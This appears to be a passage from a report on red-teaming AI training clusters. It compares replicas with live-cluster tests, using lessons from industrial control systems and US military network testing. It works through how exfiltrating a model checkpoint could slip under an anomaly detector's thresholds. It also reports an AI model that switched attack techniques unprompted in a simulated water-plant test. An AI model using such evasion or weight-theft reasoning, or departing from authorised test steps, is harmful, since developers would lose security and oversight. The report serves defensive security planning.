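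Sealing the replica also causes more ordinary problems. Urias and colleagues report that one range had no internet connection, but a device on it needed a licence that staff could activate only online. In another case, downloading licensed firmware over a very slow connection delayed the work by several hours. The organisations that supplied parts of one range often failed to pass on the passwords for their routers and workstations, so others could not log in to fix problems.

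### Workload and monitoring

A developer can easily run a small training job on a replica, but it is harder to reproduce the researchers' ordinary activity, which any test of detection needs. Hammar's artificial clients arrive independently of one another, whereas real researchers may all copy files in the week before a deadline.

Recorded traffic is more lifelike, but Nack and Bastian (2024) warn in *Navigating Challenges and Opportunities in the Cyber Domain With Sim2real Techniques* that putting real data into a simulation creates privacy risks. A recording also can't react, so if the red team disables a service, the recorded traffic continues as though the service still worked, and no user reports the problem to the help desk.

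Monitoring software is easy to install on a replica, but it is hard to make it behave as it does on the live cluster. One common type, the anomaly detector, learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic departs from it. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when the data leaving the cluster in an hour exceeds the hourly average by more than three standard deviations. On a quiet replica, the average might be 10 GB with a standard deviation of 5 GB, so the threshold is 25 GB, and stealing a 2 TB checkpoint within an hour sets off the alarm. On a live cluster with an average of 2 TB and a standard deviation of 1 TB, the threshold is 5 TB. The same theft in an average hour raises the total to only 4 TB, so the detector misses it.

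The developer could instead copy the trained detector from the live cluster, with its threshold of 5 terabytes. The detector would miss the theft on the replica by an even wider margin, because there is hardly any other traffic to count toward the threshold. A more complicated detector might flag the replica's low traffic itself as an anomaly.

Background activity also changes what an alert means. One defence that Hammar tested blocks traffic once the estimated probability of an intrusion passes 0.75. Suppose that an intrusion is under way in 1% of monitoring periods, and that 90% of intrusions set off a certain alert. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an intrusion after the alert is

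P = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × f)

where f is the share of harmless periods that set off the same alert. If f is 0.1% on the replica, P is 0.90 and the defence blocks the intruder. If f is 5% on the live cluster, P is 0.15 and it does nothing. The software and the attack are the same in both cases. Human defenders face the same problem, with the added difficulty that each false alarm takes up some of their time.

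The number of monitoring events depends partly on the sensors installed. Hammar's 64-container network produced more events than the 31-container one, partly because it was larger and partly because it had more intrusion detection systems. A developer that compares alerts on a replica with alerts on the live cluster should first check that both have the same sensors with the same rules switched on.

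### What 1% of a cluster costs

A replica one per cent the size of the imaginary 100,000-accelerator cluster has 1,000 accelerators, in 125 servers of eight. At the earlier assumed price of $2.50 an hour per accelerator, it costs $2,500 an hour, $420,000 a week or about $22 million a year. At the earlier probabilities, one live test that risks both the one-hour interruption (50%) and the corrupted week (0.5%) has an expected loss of $335,000, which is less than a week's rent for the replica. So the replica is worth its price only if the red team runs several tests on it, or tries things that would be too dangerous on the live cluster.

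The rent doesn't include storage or the engineers' time. The management systems don't shrink to 1% either, because even a small cluster needs a complete scheduler and identity system.

A developer could instead spend the money on copying every server as a container, without accelerators. At the density of Hammar's larger example, 64 containers to a machine, the cluster's 12,500 servers would fit on 196 ordinary servers. That density is optimistic, since Hammar's containers ran light services. The table assumes that an ordinary server rents for $5 an hour.

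| Replica | Cost per hour | Cost per week | Tests it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 containers on one server | $5 | $840 | Access rules and known software flaws |
| 12,500 containers on 196 servers | $980 | $165,000 | Scheduler and identity system under full load |
| 1,000 real accelerators | $2,500 | $420,000 | Firmware, drivers and a real training job |

None of the three would show everything that happens at full scale. A rare fault that hits a given server once in 10,000 days will appear about once a day among 12,500 servers, but only once in 80 days among 125. If such a fault turns off a server's access checks, an intruder on the live cluster can wait for it, but a red team with a week on the replica will probably never see it.

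Other faults come from many machines acting at once. When a large job restarts, thousands of servers may request credentials simultaneously and overload the identity system. Staff under pressure to resume training may then loosen identity checks. Checkpoint writes from the whole cluster can congest the storage network, and the monitoring system may fall behind and drop records. The 12,500 containers could reproduce the credential requests, but not the checkpoint traffic at its real speed.

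An intruder is also harder to notice on a larger cluster, because more failures happen there anyway. If failures are proportional to size, Meta's estimate of one every 18 minutes on the full cluster becomes one every 30 hours on the 1% replica. A server crash caused by a red team would stand out on the replica, but on the live cluster it would be one of about 80 failures that day.

### How the replica and the live cluster drift apart

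All these comparisons assume that the replica copies the cluster as it is today. Drift, the growing difference between the replica and the live system, starts as soon as the replica is finished, and sometimes before.

Many organisations now write code that specifies their machines, networks and permissions, and a tool such as Terraform creates them. In principle, running the same code twice produces a live system and an identical replica. *RIVA* (2026), a paper on detecting drift, explains that the two may differ from the first day because bugs in the tool or inconsistencies in a cloud provider's interface can leave a setting missing or wrong without an error message. Hotfixes, automatic scaling and emergency changes then add more differences.

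Engineers often have good reasons to bypass the code. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes three typical situations, based on interviews with a major cloud provider. During an incident, engineers need an immediate fix. When they tune performance, they want to try many settings without writing code for each. When they debug, they turn on extra logs and dashboards that aren't in the code. Drift occurs when they don't copy these changes back into the code.

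If an engineer opens a network port so that a supplier can diagnose a broken storage system, and nobody closes it, a replica built from the code won't have the open port, and testers will miss any attack that goes through it. If the engineer had instead closed a dangerous port by hand, testers would find an attack that works on the replica but no longer works on the live cluster. The tool overwrites manual changes the next time someone runs it, which Yang and colleagues point out can cause failures. It could also undo a security fix like this one, making the attack possible again.

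Routine changes also cause drift. A researcher who changes teams may keep the old team's access, so permissions accumulate. Operators may upgrade a large cluster in batches, so for a time it runs two versions of the same software while the replica runs one. An intruder needs only one server that still has the old version. At the interruption rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, the imaginary cluster would have about 29 interruptions a day, and when staff replace a server, the new one may have different firmware. A supplier can also update its remote-support software without telling the customer.

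As monitoring on the live cluster and the replica drifts apart, tests on the replica overstate how well defenders detect attacks. Staff may silence a rule on the live cluster because it produces too many false alarms. If the replica still has the default setting, the red team will set off an alert there that nobody would receive on the live cluster.

The replica changes as well. Urias and colleagues describe a range that combined captured images of their networks sent by several organisations. People then reconfigured the combined network without logging the changes, so it no longer matched the images, and the team had to reload them several times. Urias and colleagues recommend keeping current and past configurations in a single system.

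### What automatic comparison can find

A developer can reduce drift by describing the whole cluster in code, building the replica from that code and comparing the live system with the code every day. Supporters of replicas can therefore argue that drift is a record-keeping problem that software can solve, but this method helps only with what somebody has recorded.

Terraform keeps a file that lists the resources it has created. To check for drift, it queries the cloud provider about each listed resource and compares the result with the code. This detects changes to a listed server but misses a new server that someone created by hand. The unrecorded server may be the worse problem for a security test, because nobody is likely to patch it.

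Some commercial products look for such resources by scanning the entire cloud account. According to Yang and colleagues, this takes constant requests across every region and resource type, and detects changes only after a delay. Their system reads the provider's audit log, which records every change made through the provider's interface, whether an engineer used code or clicked a button. A language model infers the purpose of each change and updates the code to match. In tests with 372 cases of drift, the system succeeded within three attempts 97% of the time, compared with 71% for an ordinary AI agent. With one attempt, it averaged 80%.

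However, an audit log records only changes made through the provider's interface. It doesn't show a file permission changed by an intruder or a hurried administrator who logs in to a server, a password left in a script, or a setting in a device's firmware. A developer that owns its cluster may have no such log and would need to build one.

The volume of differences is another problem. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, presents a tool that sorts them into four levels of risk by the kind of resource and setting affected. Across more than 150 Terraform workspaces on Amazon's cloud, filtering by severity cut the number of alerts by 73% and kept 94% of the changes that mattered to security. That would make daily comparison easier for the staff who read the results. However, the missing 6% could be serious for a replica, because an attack path may depend on a change the filter drops. If ten relevant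 changes have occurred and the filter has an independent 94% chance of keeping each one, it has only a 54% chance of keeping all ten.

These studies measure tools for handling drift, but not how fast real clusters drift, which would be more useful to know. Yang and colleagues planted their 372 cases themselves, and Bhagvanthakur's percentages describe the filter, so neither result shows how often drift occurs. A developer could measure its own rate by taking a snapshot of the live system each week and counting the relevant differences from the code. If five new differences appear every week and nobody corrects them, a replica built from the code after four weeks will differ from the live system in 20 ways. Rebuilding the replica more often from the same code would not remove any of these differences.

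A digital twin is supposed to avoid this through its live data feed. *Digital Twins and the Future of their Use* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2023) proposes that security twins compare a system's configuration with a baseline and flag any changes. The paper is about power grids and factories, and it describes keeping the data connection uninterrupted and synchronised as a significant challenge. The twin can also detect changes only in the settings that its feed includes.

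### Do results carry over from simulation to reality?

Even checking every setting would not show whether a replica behaves like the live system. Hammar's platform runs attacks in an emulated network, which serves as the replica, and uses the measurements to fit a mathematical simulation. It then develops a defence in the simulation and tests it in the emulated network. The defences did slightly worse there than in the simulation. Hammar did not try them on a production system, for safety and operational reasons. The experiments therefore show that the simulation resembles the replica, but they do not test whether the replica resembles a live network.

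Hammar also derives a limit on how wrong a simulation's predictions can be:

error ≤ αγβ / (1 − γ)²

The error is the difference between a defence's predicted total score and its score on the target system. In any situation, the simulation's probabilities for what happens next differ from the true ones by at most α, added up over all outcomes. The largest reward or penalty in a single step is β, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much later steps count.

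Hammar's experiments used a γ of 0.99. At that value, an α of only 0.01 allows an error of 99β, while the highest possible total score is 100β. Small errors at each step can add up over a long attack until the limit is nearly meaningless. Hammar calls the limit a conservative worst case. It is also hard to apply to a live system, because Hammar suggests estimating α by comparing the simulation with the replica, which again leaves out the difference between the replica and the real network.

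In a more encouraging experiment, Hammar set the attacker's chance of success in the emulated network to 0.01 and gave the simulation wrong values for it. Even small errors noticeably changed the simulation's predictions of how well a defence would perform, but the defences developed with those wrong values worked almost equally well in the emulated network. The experiment covered only one scenario and varied only one parameter, but it suggests that an imperfect replica may be more useful for choosing between two defences than for predicting how often an attack will succeed.

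Robotics researchers have studied for years how well training in simulation carries over to reality, because they can train a robot in a simulation and then check whether the real one falls over. Nack and Bastian find little comparable work in security and no agreed measure of success. They planned to train an intrusion detector in the network simulator CyberVAN and then try it in a laboratory of internet-connected devices at the US Army Cyber Institute. That test would use real devices and traffic, but still in a laboratory.

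Domain randomisation, a technique from robotics, could already be useful to a red team. Researchers vary the simulation's lighting, textures and other details during training so that the robot learns to cope with conditions that nobody modelled exactly. A red team could similarly run one attack on many cheap replicas, each with different guesses about the settings the builders are unsure of. If the attack works on all of them, those uncertainties matter less. If it works only when a certain port is open, the developer can check whether that port is open on the live cluster, which is far less risky than attacking the cluster.

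## What has testing industrial control systems taught?

An industrial control system is a set of computers that runs a physical process, such as a production line, a power grid or a waterworks. Small computers called controllers read sensors and operate motors and valves, while operators watch on screens and step in when something goes wrong. The owners of these systems had to choose between testing a copy and the live system long before AI developers did, and security specialists mostly advised them to attack the copy. One reason was a handful of accidents in which a routine network check stopped a controller or set a machine moving.

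A training cluster has no robot arms, so part of that advice doesn't apply, but other parts do, especially to the equipment that supplies power and cooling.

### Accidents during routine scans

*Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a short report for Sandia National Laboratories, describes three of the accidents. Two of them began with a ping sweep, which sends a brief message to every address on a network to see which machines respond. One sweep, on a network that controlled nine-foot robot arms, activated an arm whose controller was on standby. The arm swung through 180 degrees, but the person in the room was standing out of reach. At a plant that made integrated circuits, someone ran a sweep to list the machines on the network. A system that controlled production hung, and the plant lost $50,000 worth of wafers.

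In the third case, a gas utility hired consultants to test its office network. The consultants strayed into a part of the network that connected directly to the control system, which locked up. The utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

Duggan gives no site or date for any of these accidents, so nobody can check the details, and we can't tell from three stories how often scans do harm. His explanation is plausible, though. Controllers stay in service much longer than office computers, so their processors are often generations behind and easy to overload, and many of their networks are slow. Their software is also special-purpose and normally receives only the messages its programmers expected, so sloppy programming can go unnoticed until a scanner sends something else.

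The report therefore suggests ways to gather the same information without putting extra traffic on a working network. Testers can find the machines by reading the tables inside the network switches, following the cables or listening to passing traffic. They can log in to a machine and list its open ports instead of scanning them from outside. They can look for known flaws by checking the software version against a public catalogue, or by running the scanner on a duplicate. Operators should know when any test is under way. If the process can be run by hand, people who can do that should be present.

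Some plants accept a much bolder test, in which a red team attacks covertly. According to the trade magazine Automation World, the team usually has to slip into the building and attach a wireless device to the plant network. It can then probe the network from a nearby street for as long as it likes. Many first-time clients are nervous about this, according to the magazine.

### What each kind of test can find

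*Cyber Security Assessments of Industrial Control Systems* (2010), published by the British government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), compares test methods in detail, based on the experience of Idaho National Laboratory in the United States. It starts with how priorities differ between offices and plants. In an office, the priority is usually to keep information secret, but plant owners care most about keeping the control system working, so a test that might crash it is a serious risk to them.

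The guide compares four ways of attacking or examining a system. A laboratory test uses a separate system, often a backup or a development copy. A production test takes place at the site while the process is running. In an end-to-end test, the team tries to get into the control network from outside the company. In a component test, the team disconnects a single device and attacks it.

| Test | What it finds | What it misses | Assurance it gives |
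|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Flaws in the control software, devices and protocols | Real load, outside connections, operators' reactions | Good on how well the control system itself resists attack |
| Production | Weak firewall rules, network layout, settings and patching | Most flaws in the control system, because an attack could crash it | Good on how hard the control system is to reach |
| End-to-end | Routes from the office network or the internet | Much of the control system, because the time goes on the office network | Good on whether an outsider could get in |
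| Component | Flaws open to a direct attack on one device | Flaws that appear only when devices interact | Good on that device alone |

CPNI says that laboratory systems "never truly represent production systems". They usually contain a minimal set of equipment. They don't carry a production load, and they leave out the radio links and suppliers' connections that a real site accumulates. A laboratory test also can't simulate how operators would react to events. However, testers in a laboratory can attack nearly anything, provided they don't destroy it, and a researcher can spend several weeks on one line of attack, whereas a whole site visit may last only a few weeks.

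In a live plant, testers should be mostly passive. They watch traffic that a switch copies to a spare port, review documents and settings, and talk to the staff, who often know where the problems are. They need specific permission for each activity. If they want to try an attack, they ask whether staff can isolate the target for a while, and they postpone the attack if staff can't.

CPNI claims that a production test gives a definitive answer about what an attacker could do at the site. This is hard to reconcile with its rule that testers may observe a weakness but not exploit it. Under that rule, testers can establish that a route to a controller is open, but they have to infer from laboratory work whether an attack on the controller would succeed.

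Passive work has the clear advantage of examining the real settings. The guide rates a review of live functions and configurations as giving high assurance, and warns that host and network settings on any other system will probably not be representative. A laboratory may have the same model of firewall as the plant but lack the rules that staff have added over the years.

CPNI warns about testing live systems, but it would still give the live network priority when the budget is limited. Owners can change their own firewall rules but depend on the supplier to repair a faulty controller, and finding a flaw achieves little if nobody repairs it or works around it. An owner whose supplier ignores such reports should skip the laboratory test or give it little weight. To put pressure on the supplier, the guide suggests an agreement before testing starts that the supplier will fix any flaw within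 90 days, after which the owner may describe it to the supplier's other customers.

These rankings come from the experience of one laboratory's testers, and the guide gives reasons for them but no counts of the flaws each method found. The four tests also reveal little about whether defenders would notice a stealthy intruder, because the assessment team seldom hides and the plant's staff work beside it. CPNI recommends checking whether the network's sensors detect the testers' activity, but it treats exercises against unwarned staff as separate.

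### From the laboratory to the site

In the guide's example of a production test, the team has already examined the same type of system in a laboratory. It brings a list of flaws to the site and tries to work out whether an intruder there could reach them.

Suppose the laboratory copy includes a server that collects readings from pumps. Every message to it begins with the length of the data that follows. CPNI describes how an attacker can exploit such a design by sending a false length, so that the server reads too much or too little and overwrites part of its own memory. The testers crash the server this way, study the crash and eventually find a way to take control of the machine. They may wreck the server's database several times before they succeed, which is acceptable in a laboratory.

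At the plant, the testers read the firewall rules, compare them with the ports the server listens on, and check recorded traffic for connections missing from the network diagram, but they never send the false message. They may find that only one machine, in a buffer zone between the office and control networks, can reach the server, so an intruder would have to take over that machine first. But if a supplier's maintenance connection also leads to the server, the intruder can bypass the buffer zone. A minimal laboratory copy would probably not have included that connection.

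The team doesn't have to carry out the whole attack, even where it is allowed to. Suppose it has shown that an intruder could take over one server in the buffer zone from an office computer, and that a second server in the same zone has a usable flaw. CPNI considers it reasonable to infer that an intruder could capture both, as long as no firewall rule prevents it. The team can then look for more flaws instead of spending hours building the combined attack. The inference depends on how well the testers know the firewall rules between the two servers, and at many plants the network diagrams are out of date or don't exist.

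Rules of engagement can distort either stage. If the team must start from a certain point on the network, a firewall may block its path to a vulnerable machine that an intruder could reach from elsewhere. Administrators also tend to exclude equipment they already know is weak. CPNI objects that control systems typically last 15 years, so this equipment may stay in use for months or years, and nobody learns what an attacker could do with it in the meantime.

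A footnote in the guide gives a possible exception to the caution about live sites. Testers may be able to go further if the site is offline for maintenance, or is new and not fully commissioned, because they have the actual equipment and no running process to disrupt. CPNI separately recommends attacking new systems before they enter service, to learn what a successful attack would do to the process. Tests at that stage don't include the operators' ordinary work or the production load, and settings may change before the plant opens.

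A backup system offers similar freedom, but at some risk. The test may fill its databases with invalid data or leave staff unable to return it to service quickly. The plant has no backup until they restore it.

### Two recent replicas

Researchers have since made copies cheaper and attacks on them faster, but the check against a real plant is still the weak point.

In *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments*, Pramadi, Spyridopoulos and Kumar (2026) describe SIMPLE-ICS, a virtual factory from Cardiff University. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled group that stays inside a network for a long time.) They report that none of the nine earlier test beds they compared fully reproduces both a company's office systems and its control network, so researchers couldn't use them to follow an intruder from a malicious email to the factory floor.

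SIMPLE-ICS has six network segments and 51 virtual machines, which run on two large servers and use about a quarter of their processing power. A commercial factory simulator provides two ready-made processes, making metal lids and sorting boxes by weight, and open-source programs act as the controllers. Other programs simulate the staff. An ordinary office worker visits company websites five times a day, works on shared files three times and handles ten emails. An engineer logs in twice a day to the gateway machine for the control network. One of the office workers opens malicious attachments.

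The test attack imitates the hacking group Sandworm's attacks on Ukraine's power grid. It begins with an infected email, collects passwords from the office network, uses them to pass through the gateway and changes the commands that reach the factory's controllers. Software runs every stage except the email, which a person has to send. Sensors in each segment record the traffic, so researchers get a data set in which they know when each step happened.

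Pramadi and colleagues checked that the attack could be repeated and that it left traces in the logs. They then measured the network for an hour. Messages took 0.97 milliseconds within the office network, 1.29 within the control network and about 3.6 between the two. They call these times well within acceptable bounds for control systems, but also say that safety-critical operations typically need responses in under a millisecond, which the control network did not achieve. They describe the network's throughput as close to the theoretical speed of gigabit Ethernet, but the measured rates are less than a tenth of that, even on the more generous reading of the paper's units.

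The paper claims high realism but reports no comparison with a working plant. It acknowledges that software devices may not reproduce all the timing and physical limits of real hardware, and proposes adding real devices later. The builders planted weaknesses in the account system so that the attack could move from machine to machine, so the attack's success doesn't show how easily a real factory could be compromised. The planted weaknesses matter less for studying the traces an attack leaves, which is the test bed's purpose, but staff who follow a script will make those traces easier to pick out.

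The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, operates a model of a water treatment plant for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The model represents both the plant's computers and the process they control. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how PNNL's researchers attacked the simulated plant in the summer of 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model that Anthropic has since superseded. The researchers wrote software that let Claude turn plain-language instructions into a chain of attack steps on the simulated network.

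PNNL estimates that reconstructing an attack took three hours this way instead of multiple weeks. If that means at least two working weeks, or 80 hours, the work went more than 25 times faster. At that speed, testers could repeat an attack after every repair to check whether the repair worked. However, Anthropic was promoting its own product, and it doesn't report the number of runs or the success rate. It also calls the simulation high-fidelity without reporting any check against an operating waterworks.

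In one run, a tool the researchers had supplied to bypass a Windows security feature failed. Claude detected the failure and switched to another known technique. On a replica, this saves the testers time. At a live plant, where CPNI wants specific permission for each activity, the switch would break the rules of engagement, and nobody would have checked whether the second technique could crash a controller. Tools that change technique on their own are therefore better suited to replicas, as long as the replica cannot reach the internet.

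### Which lessons apply to a training cluster

The main reason for caution at a plant is much weaker at a cluster. Duggan contrasts control systems with ordinary computer networks, where staff can usually reboot, restore or replace a machine with little interruption. A training job is closer to the ordinary network, because it can restart from a checkpoint at the modest cost worked out earlier, and a crashed scheduler is unlikely to injure anyone. Of the three accidents, the loss of the wafers most resembles a failed training run, because it damaged unfinished work, but a factory can't restore a ruined wafer from a saved copy. A developer that applied CPNI's rules to the whole cluster would give up a good deal of evidence to avoid accidents it could mostly recover from.

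The priorities also differ, because a developer may fear the theft of its model more than a few hours' delay. This changes which tests are safe. Recording network traffic is one of the least disruptive things testers can do at a plant. On a training cluster, the recording could contain passwords or parts of the model's weights, which would make it worth stealing. It would also be enormous. CPNI's testers often record traffic for several hours, but a single link running at 400 gigabits per second carries 180 terabytes in one hour. Testers would have to settle for short samples or for records of which machines contacted each other.

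A copy of a plant's control system is easier to keep accurate than a copy of a cluster. According to CPNI, the industry tends to configure a control system once and then change it as little as possible, because administrators know how fragile it is. In the earlier example of drift, five relevant settings changed each week. If a plant changes only five a year, a copy will probably still be accurate after four weeks. CPNI also asks owners to make no changes during an assessment without consulting the testers. A plant can tolerate that for a few weeks, whereas a cluster's engineers replace broken servers every day.

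However, the copy of the plant may be wrong from the start, because many plants lack accurate records. A developer that describes its cluster in code has better records to work from, but it will need to rebuild its copy far more often.

Developers may also benefit more from laboratory tests than plant owners do. CPNI has doubts about these tests largely because some suppliers don't fix the flaws testers find. An AI developer can fix the software it writes itself and can often patch open-source programs. But it depends on suppliers to fix the firmware in its accelerators and switches, much as a plant owner does.

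The pumps, chillers and power equipment in the building around a training cluster are the closest match to industrial control systems. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) widened NIST's older guidance on industrial control systems to cover all programmable systems that interact with the physical world, which includes this equipment. Its examples include building automation, physical access control and the monitoring of physical conditions such as temperature. *NIST Releases Pre-Draft Call for Updates to SP 800-82* (2026), a notice from the security company Industrial Defender, reports that NIST has begun another revision and is asking for public comment.

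The old advice makes sense for this equipment. If a scan stops a cooling controller, the accelerators may overheat, and a checkpoint can restore the training run but not a damaged chip. A fault in the power equipment could also hurt a technician working on it. Testers allowed to scan the cluster's servers should not assume they may scan everything reachable from those servers. The gas utility's consultants had permission to test the office network, and the accident happened because nobody had stopped them from crossing into the control system. A red team could use Duggan's passive methods before the first scan to find where the cluster's network connects to the building's.

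An intruder who wants to sabotage training could do it by switching off the cooling, so leaving the building controls out of the test altogether would repeat the mistake that CPNI describes. A developer can attack a spare controller on a bench and then check, without touching the live controller, who could reach it. Building equipment probably changes more slowly than the cluster's software, so a replica of the cooling controls should stay accurate longer than a replica of the scheduler.

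## What have military ranges and tests on operational networks taught?

Plant owners mostly let testers inspect a working system but not attack it, whereas the US military lets its red teams break into networks that headquarters are using. The teams steal passwords and sometimes stay inside for months, although commanders limit the damage they may do. The military also has cyber ranges, where the same teams can carry out an attack in full.

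The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, an abbreviation used for both the director and the office) judges whether military systems work under realistic conditions. It has followed tests on both ranges and operational networks for years and reports on them annually. The office reports to Congress and the head of the department.

### Who tests what

Part of DOT&E's cyber work is overseeing tests of new systems. The armed services' test agencies try out a new aircraft or radio network with the people who will use it, and red teams attack it. DOT&E approves the plans and judges the results. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which covers the year to September 2025, the office was able to assess how well 12 systems would survive an attack. It rated six as survivable, and the other six fell short mainly because they were vulnerable to hacking.

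The rest of the work concerns networks in daily use. In fiscal 2003 Congress told DOT&E to evaluate the networks of the services and the combatant commands every year. Combatant commands are the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a function such as transport. Most of these tests take place during large exercises, in which a headquarters practises running a war and a red team plays the enemy's hackers. The red teams come from the services, the National Security Agency and other bodies. Separate assessment teams record what happens, and after the command has repaired a flaw, DOT&E checks that the repair worked.

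In fiscal 2025 the office counted 16 assessments during exercises, 12 cooperative events and six long-running red-team campaigns. It also counted nine missions in which teams tested the physical security of military buildings. Those teams found weaknesses at several sites that would have let an intruder get from the building into the network. A replica of the network doesn't include the building, so a test on a replica would have missed these weaknesses.

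### Why commanders hold back the red team

The *Cybersecurity* chapter of DOT&E's fiscal 2016 report says that commanders limit attacks during exercises for reasons of safety and security, and because the exercises have other purposes. If a red team shut down the headquarters' network on the first morning, everyone else would miss their training.

Orders from above did not quickly change this. In 2011 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Mullen, told every combatant command to test within three years whether it could carry out its critical missions under a realistic cyberattack. The commands let red teams into their exercises, but they did not think they were there to practise cyber defence, so they severely limited what the teams could do.

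DOT&E accepts this reluctance where an attack could endanger people. Otherwise it wants some attacks to go far enough that staff have to restore a system or work without it, because a command that never allows this can't find out whether it would recover. Commanders have since loosened the rules. In *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, from its fiscal 2023 report, DOT&E says exercises had become more like rehearsals of real missions, especially in the Pacific, but still asks for a wider range of disruptive attacks. Two years later it still listed networks that were off-limits to cyber testing among the common shortcomings of system tests.

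Cloud companies can also limit the military's security tests. In 2023 the Pentagon was moving classified data and critical missions to commercial clouds, but the companies gave it too little access to their infrastructure for an independent assessment, even though the cloud contracts and recent legislation required such tests. An AI developer that rents its cluster has less bargaining power than the Pentagon, so it should probably agree on the red team's access before it signs the contract.

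### Two findings from one report

The fiscal 2016 chapter contains a strong argument for replicas and a strong argument for live tests.

DOT&E wrote that cyber ranges "may be the only acceptable environment" in which red teams can fully carry out the attacks of an advanced nation-state. Attacks on a range put no military operation at risk. In exercises on working networks, the authorities seldom allowed fully representative attacks.

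DOT&E had spent three years expanding tests on live networks in which a red team stays for a long time instead of just the length of an exercise. These teams found serious vulnerabilities that more than a decade of shorter, less realistic exercises had missed. Military commands then fixed the vulnerabilities quickly.

The findings are compatible because they concern different parts of an attack. In the earlier example of the stolen researcher's account, a long-running red team could show that an intruder can reach the checkpoints on the live cluster. Testers would need a replica to show what happens if the intruder also wipes the storage, because no developer would let a red team do that to a live training run. The replica's results would be reliable only if its backups and recovery software matched the real ones.

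The statement about ranges is a judgement about what commanders will accept. DOT&E did not report an experiment in which a range revealed something a live test had missed. The ranges also fell short of the military's needs in 2016. The Pentagon had four separate facilities for classified work, and DOT&E expected them to be unable to meet the fast-rising demand.

A result from the same year supports realistic testing more directly. DOT&E tested some of the military's own hacking tools, which their developers had tried only in limited laboratory tests. When testers used the tools from start to finish against an opponent who could think and react, the findings "differed greatly" from the laboratory results, and the developers improved the tools. DOT&E doesn't say in the chapter whether these tests took place on a range. But it recommends the newer high-fidelity ranges for such work, so it evidently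 believes a good range can supply much of the realism that laboratory tests lack.

### What the extra time added

An ordinary military exercise or test lasts one or two weeks. DOT&E explains that a team with months to spend can scout more stealthily, gain higher privileges, move from machine to machine and choose when to do harm. It can also hand its access to the red team in a scheduled exercise, so that the red team doesn't have to break in first. One operation in fiscal 2023 lasted about six months and involved three red teams in several parts of the world.

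Some steps in an attack can't be hurried, however skilled the attackers are. Suppose a red team has taken over a login node on a training cluster. It waits for an administrator to log in, so that it can capture the password. With that password it could use a supplier's maintenance connection, but engineers open the connection only now and then. Once through, it has to wait until somebody copies a checkpoint to a server it can read. Suppose that each of these events happens at random, once every 30 days on average, and is useful only after the one before. The chance that all three happen in time is

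P = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2)

where x is the length of the test in days divided by 30. For a path that depends on just one such event, the chance is 1 − e^(−x).

| Test | Path with one wait | Path with three waits |
|---|---|---|
| One two-week exercise | 37% | 1% |
| Twelve two-week exercises, each starting afresh | 99.6% | 13% |
| One test of 24 weeks | 99.6% | 92% |

In an example with invented numbers, a red team spends 168 days on a network, either in twelve separate exercises or in one long test. The division of days doesn't matter if the attack needs only one lucky event, but an attack that needs three in a row is about seven times as likely to succeed in the long test, because a team in a short exercise loses its progress when the exercise ends. This could explain how a dozen annual exercises might all miss a flaw that a team finds in one long test.

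An organiser can save time by giving the testing team the administrator's password at the start. The test then shows what somebody with the password could do, but not whether an intruder would get it.

Longer tests also reveal more about the defenders. In 2016 red teams imitating attackers of moderate skill or less routinely got into military networks and worked there unnoticed for long periods. They often used stolen passwords and software already on the network, so they looked like ordinary staff. Yet most of the systems that DOT&E assessed met the main security requirements on paper. In the Microsoft breach described earlier, the company took about six weeks to notice the intruders, so a two-week test would have ended about a month before the defenders noticed them.

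By 2023, defenders at several commands were stopping more red teams before they reached their goals, but teams that got past the outer defences still generally succeeded.

It is unclear how much of the improvement over short exercises came from time alone. DOT&E describes the earlier exercises as less realistic as well as shorter. The long-running teams also had the advantage of standing ground rules, which a command signs for year-round testing, and the defenders they faced were probably less alert because no exercise was scheduled. A fair comparison would need a long test under tight rules and a short one under loose rules, but DOT&E reports neither.

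A developer could keep a replica running for six months, but the extra time would add much less than it would on the live cluster, where administrators log in, engineers open connections and people make mistakes without anyone planning it. On a replica, these things happen only if somebody scripts them or does real work there.

The main cost of a long test is skilled people, whom the Pentagon has struggled to keep. Demand for its red teams more than doubled in the seven years to 2016 while private companies hired away many of the best members, and DOT&E was still reporting shortages in 2022. The cost looks manageable for a developer. If five testers cost $10,000 a week each, six months of their work costs $1.3 million, about as much as running the imaginary cluster for five hours or the 1,000-accelerator replica for three weeks.

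A long test also has risks that a short one doesn't. The red team builds up working passwords and hidden access that a real intruder could steal. The defenders need someone they trust who can quickly tell them whether a suspicious login belongs to the red team.

### Copies of systems that are too busy to test

The Pentagon now usually combines the methods in a campaign of several events. A red team may work quietly on the live network for months, leaders talk through their contingency plans, and a range event covers threats that aren't appropriate for operational networks, with a large exercise at the end. Range events are a small part of the testing, at least by number. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E listed one, compared with 15 assessments during exercises.

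The same report says the Pentagon was building a detailed virtual replica of some of the older systems that US nuclear forces depend on for command, control and communications. The live networks, a mix of old and new, lacked the capacity to support operations and testing at once, and modernisation work also got in the way. DOT&E therefore sponsored the replica, on which red teams could do things that would be difficult on the real systems. Once validated, it would also be used to try out better defences and work out where to place sensors.

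The copy covers only some of the older systems, and it will become less useful as the military replaces them. Work on the real networks has also continued. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E assessed monitoring tools on operational networks during the nuclear exercise Global Thunder 2025. It observed that defenders had measurably improved at combining data from sensors on several of the nuclear command networks. This kind of result depends on the real sensors, traffic and staff.

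A training cluster rarely has spare capacity either, but a developer can free some by pausing a run or testing between runs. This is expensive, at $250,000 an hour, but still easier than testing a nuclear command system, which can't stop at all.

DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the fiscal 2025 report, raises a similar idea for the military's own hackers and network defenders. It suggests that the Pentagon consider making digital copies of the systems these teams work with, so that testing could continue while the originals support real operations.

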